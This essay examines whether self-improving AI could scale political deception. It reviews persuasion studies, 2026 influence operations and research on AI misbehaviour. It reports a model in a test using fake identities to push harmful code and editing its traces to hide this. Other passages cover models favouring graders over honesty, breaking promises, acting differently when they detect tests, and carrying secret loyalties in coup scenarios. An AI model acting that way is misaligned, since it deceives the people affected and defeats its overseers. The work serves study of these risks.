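The formula describes the effect of making models larger, but self-improvement would also produce new training methods. In 2025, two versions of GPT-4o of similar size differed in persuasiveness by more than the gain predicted from a hundredfold increase in compute. The best combinations of model, training and instructions moved opinions by 15.9 points, 6.5 more than average. Gaining those 6.5 points from scale alone would take about 12,000 times the compute.

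The reward model was also fairly crude. It could choose only among replies that followed the same strategy, so a system that could switch strategies might do better. But the reward model added only 0.63 points to the developers' own models, possibly because those models' draft replies were too similar to give it much choice. We don't know whether better methods would produce another large gain or whether the best models are already close to the limit of such training.

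Long relationships with users could also make an AI more persuasive. The experiments on personalisation gave models a few facts about a stranger, while an assistant that someone uses every day may know their worries, habits and friends. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) asked 992 people to seek advice from a model every day for five days. Those with a personalised model differed from the others in how they sought advice and shared information. This makes long-term influence more plausible, but five days is short, and seeking advice differently is not the same as changing political views.

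### Why the estimate could be too high

The most serious reason for doubt is that nearly all participants were paid for their attention. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion in more ordinary use. They built an assistant similar to well-known chatbots and had 3,160 registered voters from three US states use it for four weeks. For the next eight weeks, one group's assistant argued against each user's opinion of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into the conversation.

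The hidden arguments moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely opinions are spread). A single openly persuasive conversation, which another group had at the end, moved them by 0.36 standard deviations. In a hypothetical vote on paying everyone $1,500 a month, the hidden arguments would have changed about 1 vote in 100, and the open conversation would have changed about 21 in 100.

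One reason is that the subject rarely came up. The assistant mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of users never saw it do so, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings. But rarity is only part of the explanation, because the estimated effect was still only 0.068 standard deviations among people who did receive the argument. A passing mention is probably much less persuasive than a whole conversation on the subject. Users also rated the assistant as more biased and were less willing to keep using it.

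This is good evidence against the fear that a familiar assistant could easily change people's politics without their noticing. The effect also did not clearly grow over the eight weeks, which counts against the idea that an AI's influence steadily increases over a long relationship. But the instruction was deliberately mild, and the researchers did not train the model to persuade. The experiment is also weaker evidence about influence operations, whose false personas can join existing political arguments.

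Opponents can also counter AI persuasion. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, had 2,144 Americans talk with ChatGPT about an economic misconception they held. A short warning that the AI was biased against their side made it less persuasive. A rival campaign could send such warnings cheaply. But the warning in this study protected a mistaken belief, so the same method could make honest corrections less effective.

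There may also be a ceiling on how persuasive an AI can become. People who already agree with a message can't shift much further toward it, and others may never give up some of their opinions. Reading speed is another limit. In the experiments with debaters, the AI wrote nearly 1,900 words per conversation, which takes about eight minutes to read at an ordinary pace, and a typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. A more capable model could choose better arguments, but it could not fit many more of them into the same time.

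### Learning from human reactions

Reed's point about missing practice data applies here because an AI system has to test its persuasion on people. The 56,283 conversations used to build the 2025 reward model averaged nine minutes each and took about 8,400 hours of people's time.

Small improvements are especially expensive to confirm. Suppose that final opinions vary by 20 points for reasons unrelated to the AI, even after researchers account for people's starting opinions. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d points between two versions of a model, a standard test needs about

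15.7 × 20² ÷ d²

people in each group. That is about 1,100 people for a gain of 2.4 points and 6,300 for a gain of one point. If a system made many small improvements in succession, the cost of checking each one would soon add up.

An AI could practise persuasion much more cheaply on simulated voters than on real ones, but this would help only if the simulated voters behaved like real people. *Political Persuasion and Endorsement in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models playing neutral social media users generally did not endorse messages that used persuasion techniques, while models playing left-wing or right-wing users became more polarised in what they endorsed. A system that practised on such voters could learn to exploit their peculiarities instead of learning to persuade people. The test measured whether models endorsed messages, not whether a conversation changed their opinions,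 so it doesn't rule out better simulations.

Reward models already simulate people in a limited way, since they predict a human reaction without asking a human. They work best for replies similar to those in their training data, so a self-improving system that found quite new ways to persuade would need fresh human reactions to check whether the predictions still held. Good data is also hard to get. The UK AI Security Institute withholds most transcripts from the experiments with debaters, partly because others could use them to train persuasive models.

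One could reply that chatbots already talk with more than a billion people, though Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues give a lower figure of hundreds of millions a week. According to figures that Velez and colleagues cite, about 0.5% of US conversations with Claude in late September 2026 were about elections or voting. Even if only 500 million people each had one conversation a week, the same share would amount to 2.5 million conversations about elections every week, more than 40 times as many as the reward model learned from.

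But those conversations do not include a measure of users' opinions before and after. A company could look for users who say they have changed their minds, but people may say so out of politeness or to end an argument. A model that learned from these statements might become better at getting people to say they agree than at changing their beliefs. To get more reliable data, the company could vary its chatbot's arguments at random and survey the users, but this would be a large political experiment on its customers. An outside group would have no access to these conversations, so it would have to recruit people or watch how they respond on social media.

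Actions are much easier to measure than beliefs, because a website can immediately record whether someone signs a petition or gives money. A system could use these records to learn how to prompt such actions. The shortage of feedback is therefore more likely to delay improvements in persuasion by weeks or months than to prevent them. The delay would be longest for lasting changes of opinion, because a developer would have to wait months for each result, however fast its AI could write.

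## Asking who would direct the deception and why

P4 is the premise that the system, or the people who operate it, would use its persuasive ability to deceive. If people direct the deception, P4 requires only one group with access to the system, a motive, and a way past the developers' safeguards. If the system deceives without orders, a defender of P4 has to explain why training would produce behaviour the developers did not want.

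### Who could command such a system

Governments, parties and lobby groups all sometimes gain when voters believe something false, and some governments already use AI in influence operations. But most groups would have to rent the system from the company that built it, and the company's safeguards might block the work or its staff might notice. A group could instead train a freely available model, as researchers did in the 2025 persuasion experiments with one small enough to run on a laptop, but it would probably not have the most capable system. The company's leaders would face fewer obstacles, since they decide what the safeguards block.

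The risk of deception depends heavily on how many groups have access to the system. Suppose each group has a 2% chance of using it to deceive voters in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one does so that year is about 87% with 100 groups and about 10% with five. Restricting access therefore makes deception less likely, though it also leaves most auditors without equally good tools.

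### Plots that need few accomplices

In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) examine how a head of state, a military official or the leader of an AI company could use AI to seize power, even in an established democracy. They note that even dictators depend on soldiers, civil servants and workers, who can refuse to cooperate. AI systems that did the same work and obeyed one person would remove this check.

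A leader could openly replace staff with AI systems loyal to the leader instead of the law. These systems could produce propaganda, censor opponents and monitor them. The leader of an AI company could also have its AI systems secretly build loyalty to that leader into the next generation. The new systems would pass their safety tests, go into use in government or the military, and build the same loyalty into their successors.

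Another danger is that a few people might keep the most capable systems for themselves. Davidson and colleagues estimate that by 2030 the largest AI company could run between a million and 10 billion copies of a system as efficient as the human brain. The range is wide because estimates of the brain's computing power differ by a factor of 10,000. Even a million copies would give one person more labour for political strategy and propaganda than any party has.

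This analysis also covers cyberattacks and military robots, but its point about accomplices applies directly to political deception. If one person ran an influence operation with a loyal AI workforce instead of hundreds of employees, there might be no potential witnesses.

Davidson and colleagues describe what a small group could do but make no claim about how many leaders would want to do it. Their scenarios require AI far more capable than today's. They suggest that leaders might consider seizing power only once they saw a clear opportunity, which makes a leader's good record weak evidence about the future. Deceiving voters takes much less ambition than a coup, so someone who would never overthrow a government might still mislead the public about a bill to regulate their own company.

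The proposed safeguards include rules against helping with coups, independent audits for hidden loyalties, and sharing advanced systems among several parties. Audits and sharing would also make secret political deception harder, but rules against helping with coups would not, because most political lies don't involve coups.

### Why a system might deceive without orders

Deceiving people can help with almost any goal. A system that is trying to win votes, sell a product or avoid being switched off may do better by deceiving someone, even if it has no preference for lying in itself. CICERO's betrayals in the game Diplomacy are the best-known early example, but they are weak evidence about politics because its players expect one another to lie.

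Training can also encourage deception. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, a grader (usually a program or another AI) scores the results, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, a model that has learned to do whatever the grader rewards will score as well as one that has learned to do what the developers want. Developers therefore cannot tell from the scores alone which of the two they have produced.

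Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to tell them apart. They took four versions of OpenAI's o3 model, saved at different stages of a training run that included no safety training. They then gave the models false beliefs by training them on thousands of invented memos, articles and other documents. One copy learned that the grader rewarded a certain style of code and that OpenAI's leadership preferred the opposite style. Another copy learned the reverse. The researchers measured

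gap = (rate of the behaviour when the grader favours it and the leadership opposes it) − (rate when the grader opposes it and the leadership favours it)

A positive gap means the model sides with the grader. The rates were converted to log-odds, so that changes near 0% or 100% would still be visible, and the results were averaged over 14 programming tests. The gap grew during training whether the documents set the grader against OpenAI's leadership, users or a fictional European law. When the documents set two of those other authorities against each other, the gap changed little.

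In a further test, on honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool that it needed to finish its task. A late version of o3 broke the promise 87% of the time after learning that the grader rewarded finished tasks, and 9% of the time after learning that the grader rewarded honesty. An early version broke it 40% and 24% of the time, respectively, so the gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78. A test about falsifying reports showed a similar pattern.

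The 9% figure is partly good news, because it suggests that rewarding honesty works when the model expects the grader to care about it. But if a campaign scored such a model on the votes it won, voters would not be the graders, and the model would have little reason to stay honest with them. However, a model that seeks high scores has no political aims of its own and would deceive voters only if that raised its score. The results therefore make it more plausible that a model could lie when a campaign asked it only to win votes than that a model would develop political ambitions.

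The evidence comes from one training run and mostly from short programming tasks, and the versions tested lacked the safety training that companies give the models they release. Some results suggest that the tendency is more general. Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that another group's training had taught to cheat on programming tests, and both sided with the grader more than the originals did. Researchers still need to find out which features of training make such behaviour more common. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) offers a mathematical framework for measuring those features.

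### The fake accounts of July 2026

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave AI agents a hacking exercise in a simulated network. It left them connected to the real internet and switched off the developers' cybersecurity safeguards to measure what they could do. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 actions outside the exercise, in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

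In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get harmful code into a real software project. It created several false identities to press the project's maintainer to accept the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the model edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

The model invented supporters to sway a decision, as many influence operations do. Nobody had told it to deceive, and it did so to finish the exercise, not to change anyone's politics. One agent also left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same exercise, and later agents found and reused the accounts it had left behind.

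AISI's set-up contributed to the behaviour. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to conclude that the exercise had no permitted solution. AISI also had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone. The set-up doesn't fully explain the behaviour, because agents also went outside the exercise in some runs where they had the instructions they needed.

Mythos 5 had described the people it targeted as "personas", so it might have honestly believed they were part of the simulation. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, tested this by replaying the incident without internet access. They took the model's summary of its work from just before it submitted the code, added information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real, uninvolved person, and let the model continue. With 16 such additions, it continued the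 attack in all 25 runs. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it still did so in 3 of 25 runs.

Yet when the researchers asked the model directly, it usually said that the attack would harm a real person. It also gave poor reasons for thinking that the maintainer was simulated. For example, it cited a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers use such assistants. Every clearly invalid reason the researchers found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated and the attack therefore acceptable.

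Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training had favoured finishing tasks over weighing evidence, though they lacked the training details needed to confirm it. If they are right, investigators may find it hard to establish a system's motive. Developers often look for bad intentions in the reasoning that a model writes down as it works, and here they might find only a mistaken belief that nobody would be hurt, even though the maintainer had been deceived.

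### Better behaviour or better recognition of tests

Developers train the models they release to be honest and respect limits, and some evidence suggests this is working. Järviniemi and colleagues tested eight models in 100 simulated scenarios similar to the July exercise. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver harmful code to an outsider, and the main reason it gave when it did not.

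| Model | Tried to deliver harmful code | Main reason for not doing so |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Outside the task or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Outside the task or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Outside the task or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Outside the task or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Outside the task or harmful |
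| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Anthropic's newer models almost never attacked, and they usually gave the right reason for not attacking. Among OpenAI's models, the attack rate instead rose from 0% for GPT-5.5 to 32% for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-5.5's clean record is less reassuring than Opus 5.5's because practical obstacles stopped it, and a more capable successor might overcome them. A separate AISI report, *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), says that Astra also used fake identities to deceive developers.

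The newer Claude models may have behaved well because they suspected a test. Mythos 5 considered that someone might be testing its alignment (whether it acts as its developers intend) in only 2% of runs, while the newer Claude models did so far more often. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement. GPT-6 Astra, by contrast, might be more careful in an environment it took to be real, because in 89% of runs it stated that the results of its actions were fabricated.

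The newer models did less well in replays of the original incident. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 often continued the attack that Mythos 5 had prepared, even though they said when asked that it would harm a real person. Only Opus 5.5 did not. A model that rarely starts a deception may therefore be more willing to continue one, which matters if human operators launch a dishonest campaign and then hand it over to AI. But none of these tests involved voters or political claims, so we can't infer from them how often a model would deceive the public.

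### What a successor would inherit

People trained all the models in these experiments. If a system trained its own successor, it might pass on its faults or find and remove them, and there is early evidence for both.

*Self-distillation* means training a model on its own output. *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (2026) reports that when researchers did this repeatedly, starting from a well-behaved model's safe answers, the model became misaligned. The researchers have only an initial hypothesis about the cause. *SAHOO* (2026) describes a more encouraging experiment, in which a monitor measured how far a self-improving system had drifted from its original goals. On three types of benchmark task, the system improved while its alignment stayed stable.

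A simple model shows how sensitive the outcome is to the quality of the checks. Suppose that each generation makes a fault more common by a proportion g, and that checks then remove a proportion c of it. After n generations,

fault rate = initial rate × [(1 + g) × (1 − c)]ⁿ

Suppose a system misleads people in 1% of its tasks, and without checks each generation would make this 50% more common. If checks remove a fifth of this behavior in each generation, the rate after ten generations is about 6%. If they remove half, the rate falls below 0.1%. The rate rises whenever checks remove less than a third.

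Nobody knows what these numbers would be for a real system. A more capable successor might be better at finding faults, which would raise c. But the checks can remove only the faults they detect. If models behave better when they recognise a test, repeated checking could remove the obvious faults and leave the ones that appear only outside tests. A system with a secret loyalty would also have a reason to protect it from the checks.

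*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) points out that a system that revises its own method of improvement could relax its standards for accepting a successor. Developers would then have to show again for every generation that the safeguards worked, which would be much harder if the generations followed one another within weeks. The survey treats it as an open question whether alignment would last through a long series of such changes, and the experiments so far are too short to answer it.

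### Persuading a few people instead of millions

An AI system might gain more by deceiving a few powerful people than by deceiving the public. The July incident followed this pattern, since one maintainer's approval could have spread the code to everyone who used the software. The online essay *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* applies the idea to politics, arguing that an AI would need to win over only the leader of an AI company, who controls software that runs almost everywhere and chatbots that talk with nearly a billion people.

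The essay responded to a friend who thought society would push back, because people, unlike software, adapt to new tricks. One sceptical reader expected AI to master mathematics long before persuasion, since evolution has already made humans good at persuading one another and a machine would get feedback slowly. Another asked what an AI would do with its new power if it still needed people to keep civilisation running.

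The persuasion experiments are a poor guide here because they measured average effects on members of the public. In the eight-week experiment with hidden arguments, the assistant had little effect partly because the subject of those arguments rarely came up. An official who uses an assistant to prepare for a vote on a bill would raise the subject every day, and might also trust the assistant after months of good advice.

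A common reply is that advisers with agendas are nothing new. Experts exaggerate the threats their own field deals with, and civil servants defend their departments. Politicians know this and ask for second opinions, and democracies have survived plenty of bad advice.

This method works only if the second opinion is independent. Suppose an official consults three advisers, each with a 20% chance of giving misleading advice on some question. If their errors are independent, all three mislead the official 0.8% of the time. If all three rely on the same AI model and repeat its answers, the figure is 20%. An AI assistant might also choose and summarise the documents the official would use to check its advice, which few human advisers can do on every subject at once.

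The familiar remedies could still work if officials used models from several companies and kept some staff who read the original documents. They would work less well if events moved too fast for this, so the danger depends partly on P2. Auditing private advice is also a different problem from auditing mass deception. A false claim made to one minister would never appear in a sample of social media posts, but there would be few enough conversations for an auditor with access to read them all.

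## Reviewing how institutions have coped with AI-made political deception

P5 is the premise that the work of exposing deception grows more slowly than the deception. To judge how the two might grow, it helps to know how long a deceptive campaign now runs before someone exposes it, how many people see it before then, and whether it changes any votes. Much of the recent evidence comes from the US midterm elections of November 2026.

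### A fake accuser in Texas

On October 20, 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas, an account on X posted a video of a man who said James Talarico had sexually assaulted him at school in 2012. Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the US Senate, had taught at that school, and the account used the name of a real former pupil, Zyon Lewis. Lead Stories' *FAKE Video Shows Man Claiming to Be Ex-Student* (2026) reports that Lewis said in a phone interview the next day that he was not the man in the video and that Talarico had never abused him. Lewis thought someone had taken pictures from his Facebook page.

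The fact-checkers also used an automatic detector, which rated the footage more than 99% likely to be AI-made. The phone call was much better evidence. If one political video in a thousand is fake, and a detector catches 99% of the fakes but also flags 1% of the genuine videos, only about 9% of the videos it flags would be fake. Someone would still have to check each one.

The video drew more than 850,000 views in its first day, before X suspended the account, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*. Researchers linked it to Storm-1516, a group tied to Russia that had spread a similar accusation in 2024 against Tim Walz, then the Democratic candidate for vice president. MPR News' *Disinformation videos, likely from Russia, are exploiting real people* (2026) describes other such videos from 2026 that misused real people's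 names and photographs to target two Democratic Senate candidates.

Human auditors did well, exposing the fake and naming a likely source within about a day, but some AI tools did worse. Almost 24 hours after the video appeared, NewsGuard, a company that monitors false claims online, asked several AI tools whether anyone had accused Talarico of sexual abuse. Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot repeated the false claim. So did AI Overview, the summary Google places above its search results, citing sources that did not mention the matter.

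The Council on Foreign Relations attributes this to a data void, a period in which a new claim is online but no reliable source has yet written about it. A chatbot that searches the web during that period finds only the falsehood. Search engines have had the same problem for years, but a chatbot presents the claim as an answer instead of one link among many. Both companies had announced election safeguards in September. It isn't clear whether Storm-1516 was trying to influence the chatbots or did so by accident.

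### Invented writers in real publications

The Iranian operation that OpenAI exposed on October 8 was much quieter. Its operators invented seven writers and placed almost 100 articles under their names in about a dozen publications, one of which had nearly two million Facebook followers. They typed their instructions to ChatGPT in Persian and had it polish the articles and write the cover letters to editors, according to Iran Journal's *Erfundene Journalisten* (2026).

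*Iran's Borrowed Faces* (Mina, 2026) describes a column by one of the seven, "Ervin B. Hoskins", that ran in a small Florida newspaper and warned Americans about the consequences of war with Iran. The deception was in the byline, so a fact-checker who tested only the column's claims might have found nothing wrong.

The operators also posted batches of comments on social media. The comments got a few likes each, many from the operation's own accounts. In their internal reports, the operators counted the views of the posts they had commented under, which made the comments look far more successful than they were. OpenAI rated the articles 4 and the comments 2 on its six-step scale of how far influence operations spread.

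OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* also covered a Russian campaign in Latin America, which reached category 5. OpenAI has exposed 30 covert influence operations in two and a half years, and this was the first it had placed so high, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). The operators said that in May 2026 they had posed as a regional education authority in Peru and told schools to hold events about Ukraine featuring Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist leader whose movement killed Poles and Jews during the Second World War. At least one school held such an event, and a Polish news report about it led a far-right member of the European Parliament to propose an entry ban on Bandera's supporters.

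AI contributed little to that campaign. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) says its operators mostly used ChatGPT to write reports to their superiors, which helped OpenAI catch them. The operators also took credit for events they had not caused. The known operation with the widest reach therefore depended on a forged email and an old national grievance, and a thousand more messages might not have helped it.

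Ben Nimmo, an investigator at OpenAI, had made a similar point to Michigan Public (2024), saying that AI helped operators write more and translate better but did not solve their main problem of getting the material to people in a credible way. The Iranian case is a partial exception, because better writing got the articles past editors and so helped to distribute them. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that ChatGPT's polished English helped the articles get into legitimate outlets, and that a similar operation would have struggled more a few years earlier.

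### Advertisements and text messages

Most political uses of AI in 2026 were less secretive. Raw Story's *‘Want some crack?’* (2026) reports that the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, had identified 220 AI-generated advertisements by October 11. Xinhua's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026) reports that they were worth more than $137 million, compared with $50,000 in the 2024 election cycle. The project says its estimate is "almost certainly" too low because AI use is hard to detect.

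Spending grew about 2,700-fold, but deception may not have grown with it, because an advertiser can use AI to draw a harmless background, and viewers may recognise a crude caricature for what it is. One of the advertisements showed a Republican candidate for governor cheek to cheek with Hillary Clinton. Another showed Abdul El-Sayed, a Democratic candidate for the Senate, laughing at a card that read "Death to America". Not all the misleading advertisements came from abroad or from anonymous accounts. *How James Talarico’s opponents use AI to boost false claims* (Tuquero, 2026) reported in June that a conservative nonprofit group had released AI-made advertisements that distorted Talarico's words and positions.

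One person could watch all 220 of these in under two hours at 30 seconds each, so volume was no obstacle to auditing them. It is harder to decide which ones deceive and then act against them, since the United States has no federal law on the use of AI in elections.

Campaigns have also begun to use AI to exchange text messages with voters. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* says that these systems can hold thousands of conversations a day using campaign-approved material, and that some try to change voters' minds. This is ordinary campaigning, and nothing suggests that the systems lie. But only one voter sees each conversation, so an outside auditor would have to persuade many voters to hand over their messages. If a campaign did use such a system dishonestly, it would be much harder to notice than a dishonest television advertisement.

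### What chatbots recognise

AI tools could also help voters identify falsehoods. In *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*, Ahmed (2026) describes how he and his colleagues at the Brennan Center for Justice, a policy institute at New York University, tested this between February and August 2026. Drawing on election deniers' social media posts, they put false claims about rigged machines and mass voter fraud to six chatbots. All six consistently refused to endorse the claims, even under pressure, though they made some smaller errors. Claude, for instance, rightly dismissed the idea that one bribed worker could rig an election, but wrongly said that ballots are counted only when party observers are present.

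The researchers then asked AI tools to make deceptive images, video and audio. Every tool produced something convincing, such as a fake federal memo about millions of ineligible voters. When the researchers asked chatbots whether this material was authentic, most got it wrong, and some failed to recognise images they had generated. The chatbots still failed after a California law began requiring companies to label AI-made images and offer free detection tools.

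The image tests gave mixed results when repeated in October. ChatGPT had stopped making realistic fakes and drew cartoons instead. Gemini no longer put a visible watermark on its images, and Meta's tool produced a fake executive order that it had refused to make in April. One tool can also undo another's safeguard. When asked for a picture of someone tampering with ballots, Runway showed ordinary mail instead, but Gemini changed the mail to ballots on request.

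The age of the claims can explain why the chatbots did well on conspiracy theories but badly on Talarico. Claims about rigged machines have circulated for years, and chatbots can learn from or look up the many rebuttals online. The accusation against Talarico was less than a day old. Today's chatbots are therefore fairly good at rejecting known falsehoods but least reliable when a new one is spreading fastest, which is when voters most need help.

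How much this matters depends on how many voters rely on AI. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) cites a survey in which only 8% of US adults said they had used a chatbot for information about the 2026 election. Many more people see AI summaries without asking for them. In another survey, reported by Xinhua, about 40% of voters had received election details from an AI search summary, although only 1% considered AI their most credible source.

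Answers to practical questions about voting were generally right about 92% to 95% of the time, with lower accuracy in Spanish. An error rate of 5% to 8% may be tolerable for trivia, but not for the date or place of a vote. These are mistakes rather than deception, but they give election officials more to correct.

### The forecast of AI swarms

The cases so far involved people who used AI as a tool. *How Malicious AI Swarms Can Threaten Democracy*, whose 22 authors include Nick Bostrom, warns of campaigns in which AI does most of the work. It defines a malicious swarm as a set of AI agents that

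- keep lasting identities and memories,
- pursue a shared goal while varying what they write and how,
- adapt in real time to people's reactions,
- need little human supervision, and
- can work across several platforms.

One operator might run thousands of such personas. Each would join a community, learn its slang and take part in ordinary conversation. Later, many would express the same opinion in different words, so real members would think most people around them agreed. The agents would track which versions got the best response and share them with the rest. People often adjust their opinions to match their peers', so an apparent majority could persuade them even if none of the arguments did.

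Such a swarm would be hard to detect with current methods. Platforms usually find fake accounts by looking for accounts that behave too much alike, for example by posting the same text at the same time. Agents that write differently, post at different times and remember past conversations would leave fewer of these patterns. Investigators could also mistake a real protest movement for a swarm, since its supporters also post about the same thing at once.

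The forecast is weaker on how well a swarm could learn. It describes millions of small experiments, but likes and replies measure attention, and the persuasion experiments show that changes of opinion are much harder to measure. A swarm that optimised for replies might become very good at starting arguments without necessarily changing anyone's opinion.

*Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues, October 2026) found no clear evidence that fully autonomous swarms were running influence operations at scale. Daniel Thilo Schroeder and Jonas Kunst, who had both worked on the earlier forecast, wrote it with new colleagues. They expect mixed operations to come first, in which people supply local knowledge, strategy and access to platforms while AI supplies volume, translation and lasting personas.

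This finding carries some weight because it comes from researchers who have warned about swarms. It is still weaker than a similar finding about old-fashioned bots would be, because a good swarm would be built to look like unconnected people. But a very large swarm would need accounts, computing power and money, all of which leave traces. OpenAI thought the operations it caught in October looked much like those from before AI, with some of the work made easier.

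### Who does the auditing now

Independent fact-checkers are few, and each check takes human effort. The Duke Reporters' Lab, which keeps a worldwide count, listed 443 active fact-checking projects in 2025, slightly fewer than the year before. For the single false claim involving the Talarico video, Lead Stories had to find and interview Lewis, run the detector, search for news reports and contact the campaign.

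Social media platforms can act faster because they control the accounts, but some have handed part of the checking to their users. In January 2025, Meta announced that it would end its fact-checking programme in the United States and adopt user-written notes like those on X. A note on a misleading post appears publicly only if people who usually disagree with one another rate it as helpful. This requirement protects against partisan notes, but agreement takes time and often isn't reached. The Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas reported in 2025 that more than 90% of the notes submitted on X never appeared, and that those that did took an average of 14 days. A note on the Talarico video that took 14 days would have appeared on November 3, election day.

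The US government has withdrawn from much of this work. In 2025 it disbanded the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force, closed the State Department's office for countering foreign disinformation and announced that it would wind down the intelligence agencies' Foreign Malign Influence Center. In *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms* (Hendrix, 2026), Lawrence Norden of the Brennan Center says that election officials no longer get the training and free services that the federal cybersecurity agency used to provide, and that the government has stopped supporting the network through which they shared information about threats.

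Norden added that new money would not quickly repair this, because many officials no longer trust the federal government enough to accept its help. State administrators told Hendrix that the states had worked hard to fill the gap and were ready for the midterms. But 50 states working separately are less likely to notice that the same operation is targeting several of them.

AI companies have taken on some of the work. They can see what operators ask their models to do, which newspapers and election offices cannot. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) lists four covert influence cases in February, and its August report, *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026), describes accounts that promoted a self-styled expert institute. Anthropic publishes similar reports. *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (DiResta, 2026) describes one from September about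 Iranian state propagandists who used Claude to draft the doctrine for their influence campaigns.

These reports have large gaps. A company sees only its own users, so it would miss a group that runs a freely available model on its own computers. Even among the company's users, many requests look innocent. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a "gray zone" of tasks, such as translating a text or building a website, that could belong to a covert campaign or an ordinary business. Each company also decides what to publish, and outsiders usually cannot check what it left out.

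### How long exposure took

The table compares the delays in the cases where someone has reported the dates.

| Case | First appeared | Exposed by | Approximate delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake accuser of Talarico | October 20, 2026 | Fact-checkers, October 21, 2026 | 1 day |
| Forged email to Peruvian schools | May 2026 | OpenAI, October 2026 | 5 months |
| Iranian operation's invented writers | July 2025 | OpenAI, October 2026 | 15 months |

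The difference came mainly from how much reason people had to check, and had little to do with how sophisticated the AI was. The video made a shocking accusation against a famous candidate in a close race, so journalists had good reason to investigate it. A competent column about foreign policy gives nobody much reason to call its author. Deception can last for over a year when it builds up slowly, because it avoids the scrutiny that comes with reaching a large audience quickly.

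The Iranian operation was also exposed piecemeal. One of its seven names, "Michael Harrison", had already come up in March 2026, when Meta stopped an Iranian influence campaign, but the other names stayed in use. OpenAI had banned all the accounts by August, but the latest article appeared in October, and Daily Kos still had its posts by "Hoskins" online when NPR reported on the operation. Auditing requires someone to find a campaign and tell the publishers, who then have to act.

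A case outside politics gives another measure of delay. During a test, one of Anthropic's Claude models sent Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved murder. Bot Mutiny notes that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable". Nobody had set out to mislead the police, and one incident can't establish a typical delay. But Anthropic had better access than almost any political auditor, because both the model and the test were its own. If the delay was that long under those conditions, fast auditing requires someone to be looking for the problem as well as access to records.

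### Whether any of it changed votes

Some researchers think the danger is much smaller than these cases suggest. In *Misinformation Reloaded?* (2023), Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier argued that fears about generative AI and misinformation were overblown. People already have access to far more false material than they read, and most of it reaches a small group who seek it out, so producing more should make little difference. Better quality should not matter much either, because propagandists could already make convincing fakes and often do well with crude ones. The three also doubted that tailored messages would be especially persuasive, and later experiments on personalisation have mostly supported their view.

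The best-known evidence that online political deception has limited effect concerns Russia's Internet Research Agency, which ran fake Twitter accounts during the 2016 US election. One percent of users saw 70% of the agency's content, and a later study detected no effect on opinions or turnout. *How Malicious AI Swarms Can Threaten Democracy* accepts this result but attributes part of it to the limits of human labour, which AI could remove. It also notes that the agency wanted to spread distrust as well as win votes.

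Narayanan and Kapoor examined 78 uses of AI in the 2024 elections and found that about half were not meant to deceive, and that most of the deceptive content could have been made cheaply without AI. Simon and Altay reviewed the evidence again in *Don't Panic (Yet)* (2025) and judged that AI's effect on the elections had been limited.

The argument about demand applies well to a flood of crude falsehoods but less well to the Iranian operation, whose readers had not gone looking for propaganda and found it in publications they already read. It also barely covers conversations, in which an AI can answer a person's own objections. Simon, Altay and Mercier wrote before the large experiments on conversational persuasion, but those experiments paid participants for their attention, which no real campaign can do for millions of voters.

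There is little evidence on whether AI-made deception affected votes in 2026. Bode and Groome summarise discussions that researchers held a few days before the election, when its outcome was unknown. DiResta notes that AI can increase the quantity and quality of foreign campaigns, but that it is still unclear whether these campaigns influence public opinion. The published figures for the Talarico video and the Iranian articles measure reach, which is a poor guide to their effect on votes.

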